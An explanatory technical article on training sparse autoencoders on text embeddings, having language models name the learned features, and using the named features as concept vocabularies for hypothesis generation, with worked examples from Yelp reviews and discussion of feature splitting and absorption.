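# Naming sparse autoencoder features of text embeddings to build concept vocabularies from data

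## From text embeddings to a list of named concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from examples. Researchers train SAEs on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They then have a language model name the dictionary entries, and use the named entries to describe the texts. They have done this with restaurant reviews, news headlines, US congressional speeches and scientific abstracts, among other things.

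People usually build a concept vocabulary to answer a question about an outcome, such as which properties of a Yelp restaurant review go with a low rating on the site's scale of one to five stars. Rude staff is an obvious guess, but complaints about a restaurant's policies and accusations of dishonest business practices are less obvious. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that both went with ratings more than two stars lower in a sample of Yelp reviews. Its method, HypotheSAEs, takes a set of texts, each paired with an outcome, and returns a chosen number of plain-English properties that predict the outcome statistically. This doesn't show that the words caused the rating, since an unhappy customer chooses both.

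### What a concept vocabulary is for

In this literature, a concept is a property that a text may or may not have, stated in ordinary language, such as "mentions food poisoning". A concept vocabulary is a list of such properties. Its simplest use is to describe a corpus to someone who has not read it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives samples from two vocabularies that SAEs produced. The vocabulary for news headlines includes economic inequality, the film industry and cats, and the one for congressional speeches includes the national debt, the Postal Service and people named Katie or Kathryn.

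When there is an outcome to predict, each concept can become a hypothesis, the claim that the concept predicts that outcome. A vocabulary can also be used in a concept bottleneck, a classifier that scores a text on every concept in the list and then computes its decision from those scores alone. A user can therefore see which concepts affected a decision, but the classifier cannot use anything the vocabulary leaves out, so the choice of vocabulary matters. There are four main ways to get a vocabulary.

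People can write the list of concepts by hand. Movva and colleagues mention several earlier studies of headlines that counted words from ready-made dictionaries. One, by Robertson and colleagues (2023), found that negative words raise the click rate and positive words lower it. Such lists are easy to read and defend, but they contain only concepts that somebody thought of, and these are often broad.

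Word counts and topic models don't need a list of concepts to start from. Gentzkow and colleagues (2016) searched congressional speeches for two- and three-word phrases that mark a speaker's party, and found that "oil companies" marks Democrats. But a reader can't tell from the count whether the speakers were praising oil companies or attacking them. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) points out that word counts also miss paraphrases. For example, "the waiter was rude" and "our server had an attitude" have no words in common. A topic model groups related words or documents, but a person (or, more recently, a language model) still has to interpret each group.

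Language models can propose concepts directly. A researcher shows the model some texts with high outcomes and some with low ones and asks for properties that distinguish them. The proposals are readable, but only a few examples fit into the prompt at a time, and testing a proposal takes one model call per text. Some researchers build the whole representation out of yes/no questions such as "is the text about sports?", with one number per answer. Opitz and colleagues judge that these representations do not yet fully match ordinary embeddings, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that generalises. The representations can also need a great many questions, so *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) arranges the questions in levels.

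An SAE first learns features from all the texts at once, without a list of concepts, and the features are named afterwards. Peng and colleagues contrast this with concept bottlenecks, where experts or a language model must choose the concepts before training starts. An SAE does not describe its own features, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes. This is a drawback because naming them becomes a separate step, which can introduce its own errors.

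### Text embeddings and their unreadable dimensions

The method starts with a text embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes for a whole text, whether one line or several pages. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Typical embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 numbers, according to *LDIR* (2025), a paper on more readable alternatives. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536.

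These numbers contain a good deal of information about outcomes. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives an example using 1,000 Amazon food reviews, in which a standard regression model predicts the star rating from the embedding alone. Its average error on reviews outside the training set is 0.39 stars. The embedding therefore reflects whether a customer was pleased, but nobody can point to the number that represents this.

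For example, suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the model marked rude staff by adding (0.6, 0.8) and good food by adding (0.8, −0.6). A review with both properties gets (1.4, 0.2). The axes are arbitrary, so each number mixes the two properties and means nothing by itself. Someone who knew which direction represents each property could still recover both. Multiplying (1.4, 0.2) entry by entry with (0.6, 0.8) and adding the results gives 1, and doing the same with (0.8, −0.6) also gives 1.

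Real embeddings seem to work in a similar way, but with more properties than dimensions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes each property as spread over many dimensions that it shares with other properties, which lets a model represent many properties with few dimensions. This is a hypothesis, but some evidence fits it. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six models reduced performance by less than 10% on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. In one model with 1,024 dimensions, deleting any single dimension changed the average classification score by less than a thousandth, and for 430 of the dimensions the score went up. If an important property were stored in only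 one dimension, deletions should lower the scores more than that.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) also gives direct evidence that changing the axes can help. It applied independent component analysis, a statistical method for choosing new axes, to 300-dimensional embeddings of single words. Many words then had large values on only a few axes, and the axes became readable. For example, "ferrari" scored high on one axis whose top words were about cars and on another that the researchers labelled "italian". SAEs are also used to find readable directions, but an SAE's dictionary can hold more directions than the embedding has dimensions.

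### One review through the pipeline

Here is an invented one-star review: "Noodles were fine, but our waiter shouted at my mother for asking about the bill. Never again." The steps and settings below are the ones Movva and colleagues used for Yelp, but the feature's number and activation are made up.

The embedding model turns the review into 1,536 numbers, and does the same for 200,000 other training reviews. The researchers then train an SAE to rebuild these embeddings from a dictionary of 1,024 features, of which at most 32 may be active for any one review. Suppose feature 417's value, called its activation, is 0.9 on the noodle review and zero on most others. The SAE's training doesn't use star ratings, so at this stage nothing favours features related to ratings.

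The selection step introduces the star ratings. The researchers fit a regression that predicts the rating from all 1,024 activations, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features have nonzero weights. Feature 417 is among them. They then give GPT-4o ten reviews on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask it to state a property that is present in the strong ones and absent from the weak ones. The output might be "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff", one of the names that Movva and colleagues obtained.

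Everything after this uses held-out data, 10,000 reviews which the researchers kept apart from training, selection and naming. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, receives each held-out review together with the name and outputs yes or no. This judgement is an annotation, and the annotating model has no access to the activation. Reviews with a yes for rude or aggressive staff averaged 2.37 stars lower than reviews with a no. That difference in average outcome is the separation score, here −2.37. (In their theory Movva and colleagues use its absolute value; in their results they keep the sign.)

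Activations are used to select a few concepts, which annotations then test, mostly because annotating every text for every concept would be expensive. Movva, in *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for the published code, gives a price of $3.50 for 40,000 annotations with GPT-5-mini, enough to test 20 hypotheses on 2,000 reviews. At that rate, annotating 200,000 reviews for 1,024 concepts would take about 205 million annotations and cost roughly $18,000. The SAE computes the same number of activations in one pass that takes little compute.

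### Feature, concept and name

Features, concepts and names are different things. A feature is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, with a direction in embedding space and a value for every text. Papers also call it a neuron, a latent or a dimension. A concept is a property that texts have or lack, whether or not any feature corresponds to it. A name is a string of words that a language model writes for a feature and that refers to a concept. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, but a given feature may not meet this condition.

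A name's fidelity is how closely the texts that fit the name match the texts that activate the feature. Suppose feature 417 is named "Rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff" but is also active on reviews that complain about rude customers at the next table. The name states a clear concept, but it misdescribes the feature because it excludes the complaints about customers.

Misdescribing a feature may do only limited harm to the hypothesis about ratings. Movva stresses that the final validation step uses only the wording of the hypotheses, and Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature is therefore tolerable, because the annotations will show whether the named concept predicts the outcome. A discovery can still be lost if the feature tracks something that predicts ratings but its name describes something else, since the test then rejects the name. There is also no such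 check when someone uses the activations under the wrong name to describe a corpus or run a classifier.

### Reading the metrics

Precision and recall compare two yes-or-no labelings of the same texts. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 100 reviews, the annotating model labels 8 as fitting the feature's name, and 6 reviews are in both groups. Precision is the share of reviews fitting the name that activate the feature, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of reviews activating the feature that fit the name, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here and is low whenever precision or recall is low. If the name were "mentions food" and fitted all 100 reviews, recall would be 1.0, but precision would be 0.10 and F1 only 0.18. The same calculation works with human labels in place of activations.

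AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks texts when the outcome has two values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two low-rated reviews score 3 and 1, and two high-rated reviews score 2 and 0. The low-rated review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a single yes/no concept, most pairs tie, which keeps the AUC close to 0.5 even when the concept is strongly related to the outcome. In the congressional speeches, criticism of the administration's handling of the Iraq war had a separation score of −0.45, meaning that the Republican share was 45 percentage points lower among speeches with the concept, but its AUC was 0.52.

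R-squared, which is used for numerical outcomes such as star ratings, is the share of the outcome's variation that a prediction accounts for. Suppose four reviews have 1, 2, 4 and 5 stars. Their mean is 3, and the squared distances from that mean add up to 10. If a concept appears only in the two lowest-rated reviews, predicting each group's own mean (1.5 and 4.5) leaves squared errors that add up to 1. R-squared is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and the separation score is −3.

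A concept can have a large separation score but a small R-squared. On Yelp, mentions of food poisoning had a separation score of −2.32 and an R-squared of 0.02, while dissatisfaction with service, staff or management had a separation score of −2.25 and an R-squared of 0.61. The R-squared values differ because the second concept is much more common. For a concept present in a share p of texts, R-squared equals p(1 − p) times the squared separation score, divided by the variance of the outcome. These results imply that food poisoning came up in at most about one review in a hundred. Reviews that mention it have much lower ratings, but they are too rare to explain much of the overall variation in ratings.

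### Where the method came from

The methods predate the recent interest in them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces this type of SAE to Makhzani and Frey's 2013 work on images and lists a 2018 application to word vectors. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) used a related technique to rewrite sentence embeddings of 500 numbers, each with a few entries from a learned dictionary of 2,000.

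Wider interest began in 2023, when Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. trained SAEs to understand language models. They trained the SAEs on the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The features they found had short descriptions such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

O'Neill and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole texts in 2024. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, had one language model label the features and another test the labels, and used the features to adjust literature searches. They present this as the first application of SAEs to embeddings from large language models. That is compatible with the 2018 work, which used a smaller recurrent network and computed the sparse values differently. In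 2025, HypotheSAEs used the same embedding model and added an outcome to predict. It selects the features that predict the outcome, names them, and tests the names on new texts. Later that year, Jiang, Sun and colleagues applied the approach to language models' responses in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, to find how one model's answers differ from another's.

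## Learning a sparse dictionary from text embeddings

An SAE's encoder turns an embedding into activations, one per feature, and its decoder turns the activations back into an embedding. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt embeddings as close as possible to the originals. Only a few features may be active for any text, so the network can't simply copy its input.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

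For text number i, with embedding e_i, Movva and colleagues use these formulas:

```
z_i = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (e_i − b_pre) + b_enc))
ê_i = W_dec z_i + b_dec
L   = ‖e_i − ê_i‖²
```

Here e_i is a list of D numbers and z_i is a list of M activations. For Yelp, D is 1,536 and M is 1,024.

The encoder first subtracts b_pre, a list of D numbers that starts out as a typical embedding from the corpus. The remainder describes how this text differs from the typical one. W_enc is a table of weights with one row of D numbers for each feature. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the row by the remainder entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the remainder points in the same direction as the row. The encoder then adds a constant for each feature, taken from the list b_enc. TopK keeps the k largest of the M results and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative number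 to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) observed in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the k largest results are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, so the ReLU seldom matters.

Each feature has one column of D numbers in W_dec, which is its direction in embedding space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, sums the results and adds b_dec. Movva and colleagues set b_dec equal to b_pre, so the decoder adds back what the encoder subtracted. They also keep every direction at length 1, which makes the activations of different features comparable. The loss L is the squared distance between the original embedding e_i and the rebuilt one, ê_i.

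For Yelp, the two tables hold about 3.1 million weights. Each training step changes them slightly to lower the loss on a batch of 512 texts. Training ends when the loss on separate validation texts has stopped falling for five passes through the data.

Many earlier SAEs used a penalty in the loss instead of TopK. The penalty, λ‖z‖₁, is a constant λ times the sum of the activations. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK for two reasons. The penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Researchers also have to find by trial and error the λ that gives the number of active features they want, whereas with TopK they set that number directly as k.

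### A worked example

In the earlier noodle review, the food was fine but a waiter shouted at the writer's mother for asking about the bill. Suppose the review's embedding has only three numbers, (0.7, 0.8, 0.7), and the typical embedding is (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). The dictionary has five features, and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we set each encoder row equal to its feature's direction and b_enc to zero.

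The encoder subtracts the typical embedding, which leaves (0.6, 0.7, 0.5). For feature 1 it then computes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.92. The other features work the same way. (The names are only for the reader's convenience.)

| Feature | Direction | Before TopK | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rude staff | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2, good food | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3, the bill | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
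| 4, parking | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5, opening hours | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.04 | 0 |

The decoder computes 0.92 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.50 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.552, 0.736, 0.5). Adding the typical embedding gives (0.652, 0.836, 0.7). The rebuilt embedding differs from the original by (0.048, −0.036, 0), so the loss is 0.048² + 0.036² = 0.0036.

That difference is exactly 0.06 times the direction of feature 2. The rebuilt embedding is missing the information that the noodles were fine, because good food ranked third and only the top two features were kept. With k = 3 the reconstruction would be exact, but that would be little evidence that the dictionary is good, since any three independent directions can rebuild any list of three numbers.

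A second review's embedding, after the subtraction, is (0.4, −0.35, −0.2). Its five results are −0.04, 0.53, −0.20, −0.05 and −0.40. TopK keeps 0.53 and −0.04, and ReLU sets −0.04 to zero. Only the food feature is active, so k is an upper limit on the number of active features.

### Why sparsity should give readable features

Movva and colleagues give the intuition that natural language is sparse, in that any one text expresses only a small fraction of all human concepts. If embeddings are roughly sums of property directions, as in the earlier two-number example, a dictionary whose entries match those directions can rebuild each text's embedding from few entries, while one whose entries mix directions needs more.

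For example, a review only about rude staff might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) after subtraction. If the dictionary consists of the three raw axes and k is 1, the best reconstruction keeps only the 0.8 and has a loss of 0.36. A dictionary that contains the rude-staff direction has a loss of zero. Without a limit on active features, both dictionaries could rebuild the review perfectly, so minimizing the loss would not favor the readable one.

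This argument gives a reason to expect readable features but doesn't guarantee them, because the loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand a feature. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure. On Yelp, a dictionary with one entry per training review would do this, and each feature would mean "is this particular review". A less extreme problem is that when two properties nearly always occur together, the loss can favour a single entry for both, since it takes up one place instead of two.

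The evidence that sparsity helps is therefore empirical. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 8.8 million web passages and half a million search queries. For each feature, they gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it, and asked for the odd one out. The model was right 86% of the time with 32 active features per text and 76% with 128, where guessing would give 10%. The trade-off is that sparser dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings less accurately. The error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average embedding, was 0.19 with 32 active features and 0.11 with 128. Within a single dictionary, features that were active on very many passages tended to be abstract and harder to interpret.

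The reconstruction error also affects what the features can be used for. When Park and colleagues searched with embeddings rebuilt from 32 active features each, the first thousand results contained 98% as many relevant passages as with the original embeddings. But a score for how high the first relevant passage ranked fell to 80% of its original value. The features preserved the general subject of a passage better than the fine distinctions between similar passages.

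### Dead features and uneven texts

When TopK doesn't select a feature, that feature has no effect on the rebuilt embedding, so training can't use that embedding to improve the feature. A feature that is never selected never changes, and researchers call it dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the features in their SAEs died when they took no countermeasures.

One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left after the active features have rebuilt an embedding. The loss is the squared distance between this error and the dead features' reconstruction of it. In the worked example, the remaining error was (0.048, −0.036, 0), so the loss would pull a dead feature pointing elsewhere towards the direction of good food. Movva and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been selected for 256 training steps. They use up to 2k dead features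 in the reconstruction and give the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32. Gao and colleagues combined a similar loss with starting the encoder and decoder from matching weights, and only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

TopK also allows a one-line review the same number of active features as a long one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed this by ranking the results for a whole batch together. For n texts, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest results, regardless of which text they come from. The two invented reviews form a batch with n = 2 and k = 2, so BatchTopK keeps the four largest results (0.92, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.06). The noodle review now has three active features and its reconstruction is exact, while the second review still has one active feature.

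After training, a text's features shouldn't depend on the other texts in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK's ranking with a fixed threshold. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept. In their tests, some inputs had one active feature and others had more than 80, and reconstruction was better than with TopK. But they used the internal activations of language models rather than text embeddings, and didn't measure interpretability directly.

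### Three kinds of input

The formulas work for any list of numbers, and researchers have used three kinds of input to describe texts.

The simplest input to the SAE is the embedding of a whole text. The SAE can't learn a feature for a property that the embedding doesn't encode. The embedding also doesn't record where in the text a property occurs. If a review praises one waiter and criticizes another, its features may indicate both praise and criticism but not which waiter each is about.

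When texts come in pairs, the input can be the difference between their embeddings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) does this for data in which people choose the better of two responses from a language model. Subtracting the embeddings largely removes what the responses share, such as the subject of the question, so the dictionary represents how they differ, such as in their use of emojis.

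Movva and colleagues handle pairs of news headlines differently, training the SAE on single headlines and subtracting the activations afterwards. The order matters because TopK zeroes all but the k largest activations before the subtraction. Suppose a second review matches the noodle review except that it doesn't mention the food, so its embedding lacks the 0.06 of feature 2. With k = 2, the two reviews have the same activations, so subtracting them gives zero everywhere. Subtracting the embeddings first leaves 0.06 times the good-food direction, which an SAE trained on differences can pick up.

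Differences have drawbacks too. They can't describe a text on its own, and they remove the context the two texts share. If people like emojis in casual chats but dislike them in legal advice, the emoji feature looks the same in both cases. Swapping the two texts also reverses the sign of the difference, so the SAE must either allow negative activations or use a second feature for the opposite order.

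The third kind of input comes from inside a language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs each text through Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. An existing SAE converts the model's internal representation of each token into activations for 65,536 features. The method then uses max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation on any token as its value for the whole text.

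A pooled feature can register a brief detail in a long document, and it can capture what a text does as well as what it is about. In one test search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such loops, while the pooled features returned a text that was stuck repeating a phrase in French. The test didn't compare the pooled features with an SAE trained on ordinary embeddings, but such an SAE can't recover a distinction that the embeddings don't contain.

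Max-pooling also loses the order of events and how often a feature fires, since one strong token gives the same value as a hundred. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over a corpus takes much more compute than embedding the corpus. The dictionary was learned from chatbot conversations, so it may fit other texts less well. Search results were better for chatbot responses and reasoning traces than for material further from the training data.

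### Why a small dictionary is enough

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Movva and colleagues used 1,024 features for Yelp, 4,096 for congressional speeches, 288 for headlines and as few as 32 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Most of these smaller dictionaries have fewer entries than the embedding has dimensions. They can be this small because each only needs to cover one corpus. A dictionary for restaurant reviews, for example, doesn't need features for computer code or Arabic grammar.

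A small corpus can't support a large dictionary anyway. With 200,000 reviews, 1,024 features and 32 active features per review, each feature is active on an average of up to 6,250 reviews. With 16 million features the average would be 0.4, so most features would have no examples to learn from. On headlines, Movva and colleagues found that a larger SAE didn't improve predictions of clicks, and they suggest that about 14,000 headlines were too few to make use of it. (The choice of M and k also affects how broad or narrow the features are, which is the subject of the next section.)

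A dictionary meant to work on many kinds of text needs to be larger. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, trained one with 49,152 features on 480 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. Researchers can reuse it on a corpus too small to train an SAE.

### Features from scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of astrophysics and machine learning abstracts. They focused on three sizes: 3,072 features with 16 active, 6,144 with 32 active, and 9,216 with 64 active. They used the auxiliary loss, and no dead features remained after training. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings modestly better. According to their fitted curves, doubling the number of features while keeping the number of active features fixed cuts the error by roughly 8 to 12%.

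GPT-4o named each feature based on the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and random abstracts that didn't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then received the name and six other abstracts, three of which activated the feature, and rated from −1 to +1 how confident it was that each abstract did so. The interpretability score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was active, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The median score across features was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the SAE, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. Scores were higher for smaller dictionaries with fewer active features.

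These scores show that most features had a pattern that one language model could describe and another could recognise. But six abstracts per feature is a small sample, and using random abstracts makes the test fairly easy. A feature for one type of exploding star could score well under the name "stars", since many random astrophysics abstracts are about something else.

The search experiment tests whether changing a feature has the expected effect. For 50 real research questions in each field, the researchers found the ten abstracts whose embeddings were closest to the question's. They then set one of the question's active features to zero, raised an unrelated feature, and searched again. This amounts to subtracting one direction from the question's embedding and adding another. A language model compared the two lists of results and chose from five options which feature had gone up or down.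 As a baseline, another language model rewrote the question's text to make the same change.

Changing features was more accurate than rewriting, by about 20% when the altered question had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original (1 means the same direction). So the features' directions do carry the meanings that their names suggest, at least for features with correlation and F1 scores above 0.9, the only ones used in the experiment. The experiment measured whether the intended change was visible in the results, not whether a researcher would find the new results more useful.

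### The SAE as a topic model

The idea that a text is the sum of a few recurring ingredients is older than SAEs and is also the basis of topic models. Girrbach and Akata argue that SAEs and topic models are mathematically connected. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model from 2003, in which each text has a mix of topics, such as 70% service and 30% food. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from the mix and then draws a word according to that topic's word frequencies. Fitting the model means inferring the topics from the words.

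Girrbach and Akata's continuous version produces an embedding instead of words. It repeatedly draws a topic from the text's mix of topics, a direction close to that topic's average direction, and a positive number for the strength. The embedding is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus random noise.

To work backwards, they look for the maximum a posteriori estimate. This is the set of hidden values that is most probable given both the embedding and the prior, meaning what the model assumes about those values in advance. They make three assumptions: a text receives many small contributions, the directions within a topic hardly vary, and the strengths of different topics are independent. An embedding D then equals Wa plus noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions and a lists the total strength of each topic. With normally distributed noise of variance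 σ², and a suitable prior, the most probable a is the one that minimises

```
‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁,   with every entry of a at least 0
```

The first term comes from the noise and the second from the prior, in which β sets how unlikely large strengths are. This is the loss of an SAE with the older kind of penalty, where W is the decoder and a is the list of activations.

The match is less exact than it looks from the formula. The derivation uses a simplification that holds when κ, a constant reflecting the number of small contributions, is large, but the penalty takes this exact form only when κ is 1. For TopK, which Movva and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues use, finding the most probable set of active topics would require searching an enormous number of combinations. Girrbach and Akata treat the encoder's choice of k features as an approximation to that search.

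*Priors in Time* (2025) also derives the priors behind TopK and BatchTopK, and finds that they treat the activations of different samples as independent. This assumption is reasonable for reviews by different customers, but less so for consecutive excerpts from one congressional speech, which Movva and colleagues enter as separate texts. The derivation shows that an SAE's loss is sensible if embeddings are mixtures of themes, but it can't show that embeddings have this structure.

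Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that together account for an embedding, and that researchers shouldn't expect each one to control a model's behaviour. This would help explain why attempts to steer language models with single features have often disappointed. It is also consistent with the search results from O'Neill and colleagues, who changed the mix of themes in a question and looked for abstracts with a similar mix, as a topic model would suggest. Steering a language model, however, requires a feature to have the right effect on all the computation that follows, which the SAE's loss doesn't test.

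To test SAEs as topic models, Girrbach and Akata linked each feature to a distribution over words and merged similar features into topics. They compared the results with eight other topic models on five collections of reviews, news and social media posts. They gave a language model five words from one topic and one word from another, and asked it to find the word that didn't belong. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the best alternative. With 500 topics, it succeeded 40% and 32% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. One of the other models consistently produced more varied topics, but they became much less coherent as their number grew.

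SAE features capture more than themes. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also reflect sentiment, length and style. This can help in predicting an outcome. For example, one feature that Movva and colleagues found in Yelp reviews activates on enthusiastic exclamation marks, which go with higher ratings whatever the review is about. Activations also don't always match how important a theme is in a text, so the 0.92 and 0.50 in the worked example can't be read as proportions of the noodle review.

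## How fine, complete and stable the learned features are

The naming step describes features that the SAE has already learned, so a concept with no matching feature can enter the vocabulary only through a naming error. It therefore matters how narrow the features are, which concepts they miss, and whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

### Choosing M and k

M and k together determine how broad or narrow the features' concepts are. In a hypothetical example from Movva and colleagues, an SAE trained on Yelp reviews with M = 16 and k = 4 might learn a single feature for reviews that mention price. With M = 32 and k = 4, it might learn separate features for high and low prices. With M = 32 and k = 8, it might also learn minor properties, such as how many exclamation marks a review has. Raising either number generally makes the features finer, but some may then be redundant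 or impossible to interpret.

Raising M and raising k add detail in different ways. Each text has at most k active features, so the average feature is active on at most k/M of the texts. Doubling M from 16 to 32 with k = 4 lowers this limit from 25% to 12.5%, so the average feature has to be narrower. Raising k to 8 brings the limit back to 25%. It adds detail because the properties ranked fifth to eighth in a text, which TopK discarded at k = 4, count towards the reconstruction.

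Movva and colleagues chose M and k separately for each dataset. They tried combinations of powers of two and, for each one, fitted the regression that selects a fixed number of features. They kept the combination whose regression best predicted the outcome on validation texts.

| Texts | M | k | Limit on average share of texts (k/M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, 5 topics | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
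| Wikipedia articles, 15 topics | 64 | 4 | 6.3% |
| Bills in the US Congress | 64 | 4 | 6.3% |
| News headlines | 256 and 32 | 8 and 4 | 3.1% and 12.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |
| Congressional speeches | 4,096 | 32 | 0.8% |

The two Wikipedia rows use the same articles but different outcomes. The first outcome is whether an article belongs to any of the five most common topics, and the second is whether it belongs to any of the fifteen most common. The second got the larger dictionary. So the best granularity depends on the question as well as the corpus, and a dictionary tuned to one outcome may be too coarse for another. Choosing a dictionary this way also doesn't check how well it covers the corpus, because the regression uses only 5 to 20 of the features.

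Sometimes a researcher wants both broad and narrow concepts, such as "mentions prices" and "mentions that the cocktails were cheap during happy hour". A single large SAE may learn only the narrow one. Movva and colleagues therefore train several SAEs of different sizes, put their activations side by side, and select features from any of them. For headlines, they pooled a dictionary of 256 features with one of 32, and the resulting 288 features predicted clicks better on the validation headlines. However, a pool can contain the same concept twice.

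### When broad features split or develop gaps

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows, as when a price feature becomes a high-price feature and a low-price feature. O'Neill and colleagues looked for splitting in their three dictionaries of astrophysics abstracts by matching each feature in a larger dictionary to the most similar direction in a smaller one. All three had a feature for periodicity, and the largest also had one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of very bright galaxy.

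Other features didn't split. Each dictionary had exactly one feature for O-type stars, which are very hot, and these features had almost identical directions. When k stayed at 16 and only M increased, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in the smallest dictionary had close counterparts in both larger ones. With higher k, the number fell sharply.

In feature absorption, a broad feature still tracks its concept except where a narrower feature takes over. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case from language models in which a feature for words starting with L may fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

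The same could happen with reviews. Suppose 100 reviews complain about prices, and 30 of these are about cocktails. If a cocktail-price feature absorbs those 30, the general price feature is active on only the other 70. A language model that sees some of the 70 will probably name the general feature "complains about prices". That name also fits the 30 reviews on which the general feature is inactive, which lowers the name's precision to 0.70.

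The loss function encourages such gaps. Suppose price complaints have the direction (1, 0) and cocktails have (0, 1). A complaint about cocktail prices is then (1, 1), which needs two active features. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct it on its own, so another active feature can represent something else in the review.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found both effects in text embeddings. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts, using two embedding models. In one test they labelled inputs by their first letters and looked for the feature that best matched "starts with a". For each beginning, the table gives the share of inputs on which that feature was active.

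| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-feature dictionary, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those inputs, and the general feature was usually inactive on them. The largest dictionary had both the narrow features and a general feature with almost no gaps.

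Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain this using pets as an example. If the dictionary has room for only one feature on the subject, the best one covers pets in general. With room for two, one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat" give the lowest loss, so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can have separate features for pets, dogs and cats. Broad features can therefore disappear as a dictionary grows and come back when it grows further. In tests on first letters, places and biological species, features matched labels best at every level, from broad to narrow, when the dictionary had 65,536 or 131,072 features.

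A single corpus is usually too small to train a dictionary that large. It is also unclear where 1,024 features for restaurant reviews fall on this curve, since the reviews cover far fewer subjects than 90 million mixed texts.

### Families and hierarchies

Splitting leaves a dictionary with many related features, and grouping them makes the vocabulary easier to use. O'Neill and colleagues grouped features into "feature families", each with a broad parent and narrower children. They started from features that already had accurate names and counted how often each pair was active on the same abstract. For example, if a sushi feature is active on 100 reviews and a food feature is active on 90 of those, the link from sushi to food has a strength of 0.9. They dropped links weaker than 0.1, kept the strongest remaining links that formed a tree, and treated the more frequent feature in each link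 as the parent. They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

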